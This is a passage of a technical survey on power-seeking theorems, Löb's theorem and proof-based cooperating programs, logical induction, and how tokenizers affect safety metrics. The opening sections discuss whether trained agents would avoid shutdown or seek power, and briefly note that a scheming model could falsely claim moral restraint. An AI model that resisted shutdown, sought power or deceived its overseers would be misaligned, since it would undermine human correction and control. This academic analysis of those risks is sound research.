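### Whole plans and first steps

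Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also samples an agent's desires at random, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. If the desirability of each possible world is independent and symmetric around a common average, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. This is compatible with the robot's 2/3. The robot is equally likely to prefer either of any two of its three plans (off, parcels and sweeping), but two of the three begin with running.

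Gallow accepts that random desires favour options that lead to more choices later, but denies that this amounts to self-preservation. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. With at most ten rounds, there are eleven plans, and only one takes the safe option immediately. If all the plans are equally likely, the agent plays Russian roulette in the first round with probability 10/11. Gallow adds that getting rid of people might leave an agent with fewer choices, since other people force us to make decisions.

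How the worlds are described matters here too. Gallow mostly assumes that each world includes the agent's choice, so the agent can care about how it reaches a result. Every act then has some chance of being chosen, at least 25% if there are three acts. If the worlds omit the choice, some acts can never be better than all the others. One example is a gamble among results that the agent could also get for certain.

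*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) partly defends instrumental convergence against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's critique. Tarsney allows any utility function over final outcomes and assumes that every assignment of utilities is as likely as its permutations. Power is then a convergent goal, but we often can't use it to rank an agent's options unless we know something about what the agent wants. It is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The permutation assumption still requires a list of outcomes, so it gives 2/3 or 2/5 for the robot depending on how we list them.

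A related conclusion does not depend on a list of states or a measure over reward functions. Suppose the robot can run for a day and still switch off afterwards in any room. All its present options remain open, so waiting is at least as good as switching off now for every reward function. Splitting states does not change this, because the same states are split in both sets of options. Similarly, an agent that could bring about any outcome would do at least as well as any less powerful agent, whatever the reward function. But the conclusion is weak, because a robot whose goal is to be off is indifferent to waiting, and would switch off now if waiting had any disadvantage.

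### The goals that training produces

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. A person might value helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would favour robbery, but that doesn't make the person's kindness a matter of luck. With blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 as further options, three-quarters of the permutations favour a crime, but the person is hardly more likely to commit one.

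Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that their "most" gives equal weight to every member of an orbit, although some may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. If training gives a 90% probability to the two assignments that rank "off" highest for our robot, running is best with a probability of only 10%, even though it is best in four of the six assignments.

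Turner and Tadepalli's proof also covers restricted sets of goals, but only if the swapped goals stay in the set. If training could produce only the two assignments that rank "off" highest, every swap that favours running would produce a goal outside the set, and the theorem would not apply. If none of the three end states came up in training, swapping their rewards would give a goal that fits the training data equally well. The count would then hold, but turning it into a probability would again require the principle of indifference.

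Thorstad doubts that training a capable system resembles drawing a permutation at random. To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not, on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, because a scheming model would give the same answer.

Thorstad also points out that avoiding shutdown is far less extreme than disempowering humanity. In the theorems, an agent that wants to save the whales counts as seeking power if it moves to a state where it can save more of them. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

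By 2022 Turner also doubted that capable training algorithms necessarily produce agents that try to maximise reward, an argument cited in a footnote to Turner and Tadepalli's paper. Rewards change a network's parameters during training, but the resulting network may pursue something else in new situations. A theorem about the best policy for most reward functions may therefore not describe trained agents. Turner and Tadepalli partly avoid this problem by treating the whole training process as the retargetable procedure, so that different rewards produce agents with different goals. They present the application to advanced systems as speculation.

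*The Veto Variable* (2026) extends Turner's caution to power-seeking theorems in general. It lists three settings in which researchers have proved or measured power-seeking: optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions, learned goals under assumptions about which goals are compatible with training, and reinforcement learning in small grid worlds. It leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable. As with scheming, researchers could replace the count with a measured probability by training many agents from random starting parameters and recording how often they avoid shutdown in new situations.

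## Agents that act on proofs about each other and about themselves

The theorems about power predict an agent's behaviour from a count of possible goals. If we have the agent's source code, we may instead be able to prove what it will do. Another program could read the same code, find the same proof and act on it. Whether a proof exists, and how long it is, depends on the axioms, rules of inference and numbering of sentences we choose.

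### Arithmetic that describes its own proofs

*Peano arithmetic* (PA) is a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. Its sentences are about numbers, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that they can also describe proofs. A *numbering* gives every sentence its own number. A proof is a finite list of sentences, so it can have a number too. We can then write a formula, the *provability predicate*, that is true of a number exactly when the sentence with that number has a proof. Logicians write $\Box\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ has a proof" and $\vdash\varphi$ for "PA proves $\varphi$".

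The usual predicate meets three *derivability conditions*:

1. If $\vdash\varphi$, then $\vdash\Box\varphi$. When a proof exists, PA can verify that it does.
2. $\vdash\Box(\varphi\to\psi)\to(\Box\varphi\to\Box\psi)$. PA proves that we can join a proof of "if $\varphi$ then $\psi$" to a proof of $\varphi$.
3. $\vdash\Box\varphi\to\Box\Box\varphi$. PA proves that if $\varphi$ has a proof, then so does the sentence "$\varphi$ has a proof".

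*Löb's theorem*, from 1955, concerns sentences for which PA can prove "if this has a proof, then it is true". The theorem is that PA can prove this only for sentences it can already prove outright:

$$\text{if } \vdash\Box\varphi\to\varphi, \text{ then } \vdash\varphi .$$

The proof also requires the *diagonal lemma*. For any formula $F$, this lemma gives a sentence that PA proves equivalent to $F$ applied to that sentence's own number.

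1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence $\psi$ equivalent to $\Box\psi\to\varphi$.
2. Suppose $\psi$ has a proof. Then $\Box\psi\to\varphi$ has one too, and by the third condition so does $\Box\psi$. Joining these gives a proof of $\varphi$. PA can follow this reasoning, so $\vdash\Box\psi\to\Box\varphi$.
3. We assumed $\vdash\Box\varphi\to\varphi$, so $\vdash\Box\psi\to\varphi$.
4. This is equivalent to $\psi$, so $\vdash\psi$, and by the first condition $\vdash\Box\psi$.
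5. Steps 3 and 4 together give $\vdash\varphi$.

If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", then $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ is equivalent to "PA is consistent". By Löb's theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it proves 0 = 1, which is *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*.

### Two programs that wait for each other

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other player does, so two players who choose separately will both defect.

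Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, but if we add a comment to one copy or translate it into another language, both defect.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the test for identical code with a search for a proof. Their program *FairBot* cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it seems that each would wait for the other and then defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking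 dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, none of whom at first gave the right answer with a valid argument.

Let $A$ be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and $B$ be "the second cooperates with the first". By the definition of FairBot, PA proves

$$\Box B\to A \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Box A\to B .$$

Suppose "$A$ and $B$" has a proof. Then $A$ and $B$ each have one, so both programs cooperate, which makes "$A$ and $B$" true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves $\Box(A\wedge B)\to(A\wedge B)$. PA therefore proves $A\wedge B$ by Löb's theorem. Each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

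The argument depends on which action needs a proof. Consider a program that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. The same derivation with the two actions swapped shows that two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it sounds more generous than FairBot.

### Changing the language, the axioms or the method

Barasz and colleagues point out that FairBots cooperate even if their programmers used different programming languages, numberings or axioms. The two formal systems only need to share a common core in which Löb's theorem holds and which proves that both systems contain it. One FairBot could search for proofs in PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent", and the other in PA plus "PA is inconsistent". These systems contradict each other, but both include everything PA proves. A proof of $A\wedge B$ in PA would therefore lead both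 programs to cooperate, and the derivation can be carried out in PA.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the derivation for an unspecified formal system and assumes at the last step that the system is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true sentences. Two FairBots cooperate without this assumption, because each acts on the proof whether or not the system is sound. Soundness does matter for safety, however. Against an opponent that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1, the FairBot with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" will prove that the opponent cooperates. It will then cooperate and get 0, because the opponent defects.

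FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, though it would score a point more by defecting. *PrudentBot*, also from Barasz and colleagues, avoids this by adding a second test. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and a stronger system, PA plus "PA is consistent", proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. If both searches used PA, PrudentBot would not cooperate with its own copy. To prove that the copy defects against the defector, we have to show that PA doesn't prove the defector cooperates. PA proves that the defector defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. Ruling this out requires the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove. The choice of axioms therefore matters more to PrudentBot than to FairBot, but the second system can be stronger than PA plus "PA is consistent" without making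 PrudentBot exploitable.

A program that simulates its opponent can also cooperate with programs that rely on proofs. One such program cooperates with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise runs its opponent's code and copies the result. Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that this program and FairBot cooperate with each other. The simulating program also cooperates with a version of PrudentBot that requires its opponent to defect against the constant defector with probability at least $\theta$, as long as $\theta\le 1-\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, a PrudentBot that requires 90% will cooperate with it, but one that requires 99% will defect.

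### Which numberings are safe

These derivations all rely on Löb's theorem, so they need the derivability conditions and the diagonal lemma. The logician Albert Visser identified three choices in expressing a theory's consistency as a sentence of arithmetic: a proof system, a numbering, and a formula that lists the axioms. *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings* (Grabmayr, 2018) settled how much depends on the numbering.

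The theorem fails for some numberings. Suppose we give even numbers to the sentences that PA proves and odd numbers to all other expressions. The formula "$x$ is even" is then true of exactly the provable sentences, and it meets all three derivability conditions. But PA proves that the number of "0 = 1" is odd, so in this numbering it proves its own consistency.

The diagonal lemma fails. Suppose some sentence $G$ were equivalent to "the number of $G$ is odd". If PA proved $G$, the number of $G$ would be even, and PA would also refute $G$. So PA doesn't prove $G$, and the number of $G$ is odd. But PA can verify that a particular number is odd, so it proves $G$, which is a contradiction.

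No program can use this numbering, because assigning the numbers would require deciding which sentences are provable. Grabmayr therefore requires an *acceptable* numbering to be at least computable, meaning that a program can tell which numbers belong to expressions and can calculate a compound expression's number from those of its parts. The theorem can fail even if only one operation is not computable. Grabmayr constructs a numbering in which a program can calculate every operation except negation, and under it PA again proves its own consistency.

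The invariance theorem says that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic doesn't prove its own consistency, whichever acceptable numbering is used and whichever predicate meets the derivability conditions in that numbering. The proof resembles the one for Kolmogorov complexity, with a translation between numberings in place of an interpreter. A program can convert numbers in any acceptable numbering into numbers in any other. A predicate that meets the conditions in the first numbering therefore has a counterpart in the second, and the theory proves that the two consistency statements are equivalent. Grabmayr notes that a similar proof works for Löb's theorem, so two FairBots cooperate under every acceptable numbering.

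### Predicates that pick out the right sentences and still fail

Even with an ordinary numbering, we can break the derivation by switching to a different predicate that is still true of exactly the provable sentences. *Current Research on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Cheng, 2020) surveys several examples.

Solomon Feferman changed the formula that lists the axioms so that it lists a sentence only if the sentence is an axiom of PA and the axioms numbered up to and including it are consistent with each other. Since PA is consistent, the formula still lists exactly the axioms of PA. But PA can now prove that no contradiction follows from the listed axioms, because a contradiction would use finitely many of them, and the one with the largest number is listed only if the axioms up to it are consistent. Feferman's predicate violates the third condition. A finite search cannot confirm that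 a sentence belongs on this list, because that would require ruling out every proof of a contradiction. Gödel's second theorem holds for every list on which a search can confirm each entry, including any list that a program can print.

J. Barkley Rosser changed what counts as a proof. A sentence is *Rosser-provable* if it has a proof and no earlier proof refutes it. To show in PA that "0 = 1" isn't Rosser-provable, one only has to find a proof that 0 is not 1 and check that none of the finitely many earlier proofs is a proof of "0 = 1". Every Rosser provability predicate violates the second or third condition, and some violate both.

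A program can search for a proof that its opponent cooperates and a proof that its opponent defects, then act on whichever it finds first. This is a natural way to write a search, but it uses Rosser's notion of provability, to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply. When two such programs face each other, a proof that both cooperate would make its conclusion true, and so would a proof that both defect. The programs' definition doesn't determine which of these proofs exists.

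Georg Kreisel used a self-referential sentence instead. In 1952 Leon Henkin had asked whether a sentence that states its own provability is provable. With the usual predicate it is, by Löb's theorem. Kreisel showed that the answer depends on the formula for provability. Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023), in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics*, work through a shorter version due to Henkin. Start with a sentence whose own number is $t$:

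$$t\neq t \;\text{ and sentence number } t \text{ has a proof.}$$

PA refutes this sentence, because $t$ equals itself. We can define a new predicate, "$x\neq t$ and sentence number $x$ has a proof". It excludes only a sentence that PA refutes anyway, so it is still true of exactly the provable sentences. Applying it to $t$ gives the original sentence, so that sentence states its own provability in the new sense, even though PA refutes it.

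We can do the same to FairBot. Suppose its proof checker works normally, except that it always rejects the sentence "my opponent cooperates with me" when the opponent is a copy. The two copies then defect, so the rejected sentence is false. If PA is sound, the sentence has no proof, and rejecting it was correct. Testing the checker would never reveal a mistake, yet the exception changes the outcome from cooperation to defection.

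| Construction | What it changes | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers for provable sentences | numbering | diagonal lemma |
| Feferman | list of axioms | third condition |
| Rosser | what counts as a proof | second or third condition, or both |
| Kreisel, in Henkin's version | one sentence | second condition |

Grabmayr and colleagues call the refutable sentence *accidental*, because Gödel's standard method of constructing a self-referential sentence gives a provable one even for the altered predicate. They also produce a refutable sentence by changing an ordinary numbering in one place. In *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I*, Halbach and Visser trace the behaviour of such sentences to the coding, the formula and the method of obtaining self-reference. *The Henkin Sentence* calls Löb's answer to Henkin's question extremely robust, but suggests that this answer may be an exception. The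 answer can change with the coding for a sentence that states its own truth, when "truth" is restricted to a simple class of sentences.

### Programs with a limited search

FairBot as defined so far isn't a real program, because no program can decide in general whether a proof exists. Critch studied a version, FairBot$_k$, that searches only for proofs of up to $k$ characters. The proof system, the remaining item on Visser's list, now matters a great deal, because two complete proof systems for PA prove the same theorems but may need proofs of very different lengths.

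Write $\Box_n\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ has a proof of at most $n$ characters". Critch's theorem uses a function $\mathcal{E}$ that limits how much a proof grows when the system has to prove that the proof exists. If $\varphi$ has a proof of $n$ characters, then $\Box_n\varphi$ has one of at most $\mathcal{E}(n)$. Let $p(k)$ be a statement about a number $k$, and let $f(k)$ be a computable limit that grows faster than $\mathcal{E}(c\log k)$ for every constant $c$. Then

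$$\text{if } \vdash \forall k\; \big(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)\to p(k)\big), \text{ then for some } \hat{k},\; \vdash \forall k>\hat{k}\;\; p(k).$$

The logarithm appears because writing $k$ in binary takes about $\log_2 k$ digits. For two FairBots, $p(k)$ is "FairBot$_k$ cooperates with its copy" and $f(k)$ is $k$. By the theorem, they cooperate once $k$ exceeds the threshold $\hat{k}$. Critch also proved a version for two different programs that follow a similar rule, provided each searches further when its opponent's code is longer.

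The threshold depends on the proof system. Suppose the shortest proof of cooperation takes $1{,}000 + 50\log_2 k$ characters in one system and 100 times as many in another, where $k$ is the limit on proof length. The proof fits within the limit when $k$ is above about 1,530 in the first system and about 188,000 in the second. Two FairBots with a limit of 10,000 characters would therefore cooperate in the first system and defect in the second. Both systems have a threshold, but whether a particular pair of programs cooperates can depend on which system they use.

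### How much longer a proof can get

Logicians know most about how switching proof systems affects proof length in *propositional logic*, which deals only with combinations of true-or-false statements. A *Frege system* is the usual textbook kind of proof system, with a finite number of axiom patterns and rules such as "from $\varphi$ and $\varphi\to\psi$, infer $\psi$". Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow proved in the 1970s that any Frege system can simulate any other with at most polynomial growth in proof length.

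When both systems use the same logical operators, each rule of the first system is a valid inference that the second can derive once as a general pattern. To translate a proof, we replace each use of a rule with a copy of its derivation. If no derivation takes more than 10 lines, a proof of 1,000 lines becomes one of at most 10,000. Systems with different operators need a more careful translation, but the growth is still polynomial. For Kolmogorov complexity, by contrast, we include the interpreter only once, so it adds a fixed number of bits.

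Weaker systems can need much longer proofs. *Resolution*, which many automated provers use, works only with lists of alternatives such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". By the pigeonhole principle, $n+1$ pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only $n$ holes. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proofs of this principle grow exponentially with $n$. Samuel Buss showed two years later that Frege systems can prove it by counting, with proofs of polynomial length. In the logic of "all" and "some", forbidding lemmas can make proofs longer by a tower of exponentials.

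Critch's condition for FairBot requires $\mathcal{E}(c\log k)$ to grow more slowly than $k$. If $\mathcal{E}(n)$ is $n^3$, then $\mathcal{E}(c\log k)$ is $(c\log k)^3$, which eventually falls far below $k$. If $\mathcal{E}(n)$ is $2^n$, it is $2^{c\log_2 k}=k^c$, which exceeds $k$ when $c$ is above 1. The guarantee therefore still holds after a change to any system where $\mathcal{E}$ remains polynomial, although $\hat{k}$ may be larger, but it can fail if $\mathcal{E}$ is exponential. Critch expects $\mathcal{E}$ to be roughly linear for practical theorem provers.

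If we add to PA a single axiom that it cannot prove, some theorems that PA could already prove also get much shorter proofs, and no computable function bounds how much shorter.

The choice of numbering also needs to be rechecked here, because Critch's proof uses a diagonal lemma for formulas with a variable parameter, and Grabmayr's methods don't extend to that version. A program can translate between any two acceptable numberings, but the theory may be unable to prove that the translation always finishes. Grabmayr gives an acceptable numbering in which adding "$\to 0=0$" to a sentence increases its number too fast for the theory to prove that the result always exists. Compact numberings of the kind Critch has in mind should avoid this problem, but a general theorem would need a stricter definition of "acceptable".

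### The agent that takes 5 dollars

An agent can also search for proofs about its own actions. In the *5 and 10 problem*, an agent must take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and it knows its own code and the rules. It looks for a proof of what it would get from each action, and then takes the action with the larger amount. Let $A$ be the bill it takes and $U$ the money it ends up with. Two of the sentences it might prove are

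$$\text{Good:}\quad (A=5\to U=5)\wedge(A=10\to U=10),$$

$$\text{Bad:}\quad (A=5\to U=5)\wedge(A=10\to U=0).$$

Suppose the agent looks for a proof of the bad sentence first and takes 5 if it finds one. Otherwise it looks for a proof of the good sentence and takes 10 if it finds one.

If the bad sentence has a proof that the agent can find, the agent takes 5 dollars, which makes the first half of the sentence true. The second half, "if $A=10$, then $U=0$", is also true, because in logic it is true whenever $A$ is not 10. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if the bad sentence has a proof, then it is true". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves the bad sentence. When the agent's search has a limit, this step uses Critch's version of the theorem and requires the limit to be large enough. The agent finds the proof and takes 5 dollars.

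Everything the agent proved is true, so it has made no logical mistake. The sentence "if I take 10, I get 0" is true only because the agent acts on it. If we reverse the order of the search, the agent first finds a proof of the good sentence, which follows directly from the rules, and takes 10. If PA is consistent, the bad sentence then has no proof.

Searching for short proofs first won't always solve the problem, even though the direct proof is so short, because length depends on the proof system. We could add a one-symbol proof of the bad sentence to the agent's system. The agent would find this proof first and take 5, which would make the sentence true, so the system would still be sound.

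### Acting against the proof

A known repair adds a first step. For each action, the agent looks for a proof that it will *not* take that action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately.

If the system is consistent, the agent never finds a proof that it won't take 10. If it found one, it would take 10, and the system could prove this by working through the agent's finite computation. The system would then prove both that the agent takes 10 and that it doesn't.

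The repair also removes the proof of the bad sentence. Taking 10 gives 10 dollars by the rules but 0 by the bad sentence, so together they imply that the agent doesn't take 10. A few more lines would therefore turn a proof of the bad sentence into a proof of "$A\neq 10$". If the new search's limit is large enough to include those lines, no proof of the bad sentence is short enough for the agent to find. The agent finds the proof of the good sentence and takes 10, whichever sentence it looks for first. The one-symbol proof no longer works either, because adding it would now make the system inconsistent.

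This conclusion holds for every consistent system in which the direct proof fits within the limit. The proof system affects only how much further the first search has to go. However, with this repair, a fault in the proof checker could be dangerous. For example, if the checker wrongly accepted a proof that the agent would never open a certain valve, the agent would open it.

### Beliefs instead of proofs

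An agent that acts only on proofs cannot use a sentence it has neither proved nor disproved. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed *logical induction*, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and revise them over time. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true, while a separate program slowly lists theorems. A *logical inductor* is any computable sequence of prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit, meaning that no such strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

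Several guarantees hold for every logical inductor:

- The probability of each sentence settles towards a limit. The limit is 1 if the theory proves the sentence and 0 if it refutes it.
- If a program can quickly list a series of theorems, the inductor learns to give each one a probability near 1 about as fast as the program lists them, even if their proofs take far longer to find. A trader could otherwise profit by buying the shares whenever they were cheap.
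- If the theory neither proves nor refutes a sentence, its limiting probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

These conclusions don't depend on which proof comes first. The second also holds however long the proofs are, so changing to a proof system with exponentially longer proofs doesn't affect it, though such a change can invalidate Critch's guarantee for FairBot.

A logical inductor's guarantees are about the long run. We can replace its prices for the first million days with any others, and it is still a logical inductor, because a strategy can make only a limited profit in that time. The definition therefore doesn't restrict what an inductor believes on any particular day. Solomonoff induction has the same weakness, since two reasoners agree only in the limit.

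Even in the limit, two inductors can assign different probabilities to an undecidable sentence. For example, if both are built over PA, one might settle near 0.9 on the consistency of PA and the other near 0.2. PA neither proves nor disproves that sentence, so no theorem will ever correct either inductor. Two Solomonoff predictors, by contrast, keep receiving data about what they disagree on.

An inductor's beliefs can also be self-fulfilling when an agent acts on them. Suppose an agent estimates what it would get from each bill and takes the one with the higher estimate. If its estimate for the 10-dollar bill starts low enough, it may avoid that bill forever, like AIXI with a dogmatic prior. A repair similar to the earlier one is to make the agent take any action whose probability falls below some small $\varepsilon$. The agent then tests its estimates, but it sometimes has to take an action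 it expects to be harmful.

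## Measurements that count tokens

The number of *tokens*, or pieces of text, in a language model's output depends on the model's tokenizer, just as the length of a proof depends on the proof system. Even so, many safety measurements use the token as their unit.

### How a tokenizer cuts text

Most current tokenizers use *byte-pair encoding*. A program builds the *vocabulary*, the fixed list of tokens a model can use, starting with the 256 possible bytes (an English letter takes one byte). It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose. To tokenize a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and makes the same joins in the same order.

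Common words therefore become single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. *The Nordic token tax* (Silfverström, 2026) gives an example from the vocabulary of GPT-6.1, which has about 200,000 entries. "Meeting" is one token, but its Swedish translation "mötet" is two, "mö" and "tet". Across twelve models, the same 3,000 sentences took 32% to 68% more tokens in Swedish than in English.

A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, and the result is the text's *canonical* tokenization. But the same vocabulary usually allows other tokenizations. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "cat" with a space before it, which can be, for instance, a single token or a space followed by "cat". These four characters can be split at any combination of three places, so there are up to eight token sequences. The number grows exponentially with the length of the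 text.

A language model gives some probability to each of these sequences, so the probability of a string $x$ is a sum over all the token sequences $t$ that spell it:

$$P(x) = \sum_{t \text{ spells } x} P(t).$$

Researchers usually count only the canonical token sequence when they compute a text's probability. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated that this changes the log-probability by no more than 0.5% in most cases, but by more for texts with long, complex words.

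At least five quantities in safety research depend on how many tokens a text has:

- *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text. Researchers use it, for example, to check whether safety training has damaged a model's ability to predict ordinary text.
- The *KL penalty* keeps a model near its starting point during fine-tuning. It lowers the model's reward as its token probabilities move away from those of the original model.
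- *Reasoning length* is the number of tokens a model writes before its answer.
- An *evaluation budget* limits how many tokens a model may write during a test.
- The *depth* of safety training is the number of opening tokens in a reply whose probabilities the training changes substantially.

### One string with two perplexities

If a model gives a text of $N$ tokens a total probability of $P$, its perplexity is

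$$2^{\,-\frac{1}{N}\log_2 P}.$$

Suppose two models both give a 12-character string a probability of $2^{-12}$, so its total log-probability is −12 bits. One model's tokenizer splits the string into 3 tokens and the other's into 4.

| | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 12 bits | 12 bits |
| Bits per token | 4 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 16 | 8 |
| Bits per character | 1 | 1 |

The second model's perplexity is half the first's, although they predict the string equally well. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) describes this as a bias against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences. It recommends *bits per byte*, which is the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes in the text.

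Bits per byte works for comparing predictions of the same text, but it can mislead across languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) reports that a character in Khmer script typically takes three bytes, while a Latin letter takes one. If a model needs 6 bits to predict a character in either script, it scores 2 bits per byte in Khmer and 6 in English.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that bits per byte also favours some tokenizers before any training. A model that has learned nothing gives each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, so

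$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \log_2 V .$$

A larger vocabulary reduces the first factor and increases the second. On English web text, the product is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Although the model is untrained, the tokenizer has already learned common strings, which its vocabulary contains as single tokens.

No other metric can avoid this without giving up something else. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that a metric cannot have all three of these properties:

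- Only the true distribution gets the best expected score.
- Models that give every text the same probability get the same score.
- All untrained models get the same score.

To see why, suppose that two untrained models, A and B, make different predictions and that A's predictions happen to be the true distribution. Some model C with A's tokenizer makes the same predictions as B. A scores better than C by the first property, and C scores the same as B by the second. So A scores better than B, which contradicts the third property. Bits per byte lacks only the third property. This seems the right property to give up when comparing finished systems, because the advantage a tokenizer gives before training is a real part of how well the system predicts.

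Even a fair measure of prediction may be a poor guide to ability. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared models with the same layers and training documents but 85 different tokenizers. On four benchmarks, the correlation between bits per byte and the model's score ranged from +0.02 to −0.30, where a strong link would be close to −1. They found a likely reason in other experiments, which included models from *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) that differ only in their tokenizers. On multiple-choice questions, most of the difference in bits per byte came from the total probability a model gave to the listed answers, but accuracy depends only on which of those answers gets the most probability.

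### Totals and averages

The total in the example is 12 bits for both tokenizers because a one-to-one recoding gives each text a new name without changing its probability. Any total that depends only on these probabilities therefore survives exactly. One such total is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far a distribution $P$ is from another distribution $Q$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} .$$

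*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) derives that, for two language models with the same tokenizer, the KL divergence over whole token sequences equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. A KL penalty on this sum doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits the text, as long as the recoding is one-to-one, but a penalty on the average per token does. If fine-tuning moves a model by 12 bits over a reply, the average is 4 bits per token with a tokenizer that splits the reply into 3 tokens, and 3 bits with one that splits it into 4. A limit of 3.5 bits per token would forbid the change with the first tokenizer and allow it with the second.

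The step from token sequences to strings is not one-to-one, because several sequences can spell the same string. If a single model gave a probability of $2^{-12}$ to both the 3-token and the 4-token sequence, the string's probability would be at least $2^{-11}$. For divergences, we can use the chain rule, which *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states in its general form:

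$$D_{\text{tokens}} = D_{\text{strings}} + \mathbb{E}_{x}\, D\big(P(t\mid x)\,\|\,Q(t\mid x)\big).$$

The last term compares how the two models split the same string into tokens. It is never negative, so the divergence over strings is at most the divergence over token sequences.

Suppose $P$ always writes "cat" as one token, while $Q$ writes it as one token half the time and as two tokens the other half. The text looks the same to a reader, so the divergence over strings is zero, but the divergence over token sequences is 1 bit. Token divergence is still useful to a developer who wants to limit how much fine-tuning changes a model's text, because it is an upper bound on the string divergence. Keeping it small guarantees a small change in the text, though a large value may partly reflect different ways of splitting the same words into tokens.

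### When a token model can learn the right distribution

Developers want a model of text, but they train a model of token sequences and decode its output. Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundations of Tokenization*, worked out when this is sound. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution of texts, $\tau$ the encoder that turns text into tokens, and $\kappa$ the decoder that turns tokens back into text. Suppose that with more and more data, the model converges to the true distribution of token sequences. Its decoded output then converges to the true distribution of texts if and only if

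$$\kappa\tau p^* = p^* .$$

This means that if we draw texts from the true distribution, encode them and decode them, the results must have the same distribution. A tokenizer that converts capital letters to lowercase fails this requirement. If "Polish" has a probability of 0.3 and "polish" 0.1, the decoded probabilities are 0 and 0.4, and no amount of data will correct them.

An *exact* tokenizer returns every text unchanged after encoding and decoding, so it meets the condition whatever the true distribution is. Gastaldi and colleagues prove that only exact tokenizers meet it for every distribution. A tokenizer that isn't exact can still meet it for a particular distribution, for example by swapping two equally likely texts.

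The theorem is about the limit, but a real model has seen only finite data and usually gives some probability to non-canonical sequences, which the tokenizer would never produce.

### Converting a model to characters or bytes

We can also calculate a token model's predictions for the next character or byte. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) shows why this requires care. After the words "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 gives a probability of 0.98 to the token " one", which includes the space before the word. If the prompt already ends with a space, the probability of "one" falls to $5\times10^{-7}$, because in the training data that space is nearly always part of the same token as the word after it.

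The correct calculation sums the probabilities of all token sequences that begin with the prompt's characters, including those whose last token runs past the end of the prompt. The number of these sequences can grow exponentially with the prompt's length, so Vieira and colleagues also give an approximation that keeps only the most probable ones.

In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider only canonical sequences. With byte-pair encoding, the text near the end of a prompt can affect only the last few token boundaries, so there are few possibilities to check. In their test, ordinary use of the model took 23.5 tokens of computation on average, and their method added 0.72. The exact method of Vieira and colleagues would have taken about $2\times10^{30}$ tokens. The two methods give the same answer except for the probability that the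 model puts on non-canonical sequences.

Converting two models to predict bytes lets us compare their predictions step by step even if their vocabularies differ. The conversion doesn't undo the effect of each model's tokenizer on what the model learned.

### How the tokenizer affects a trained model

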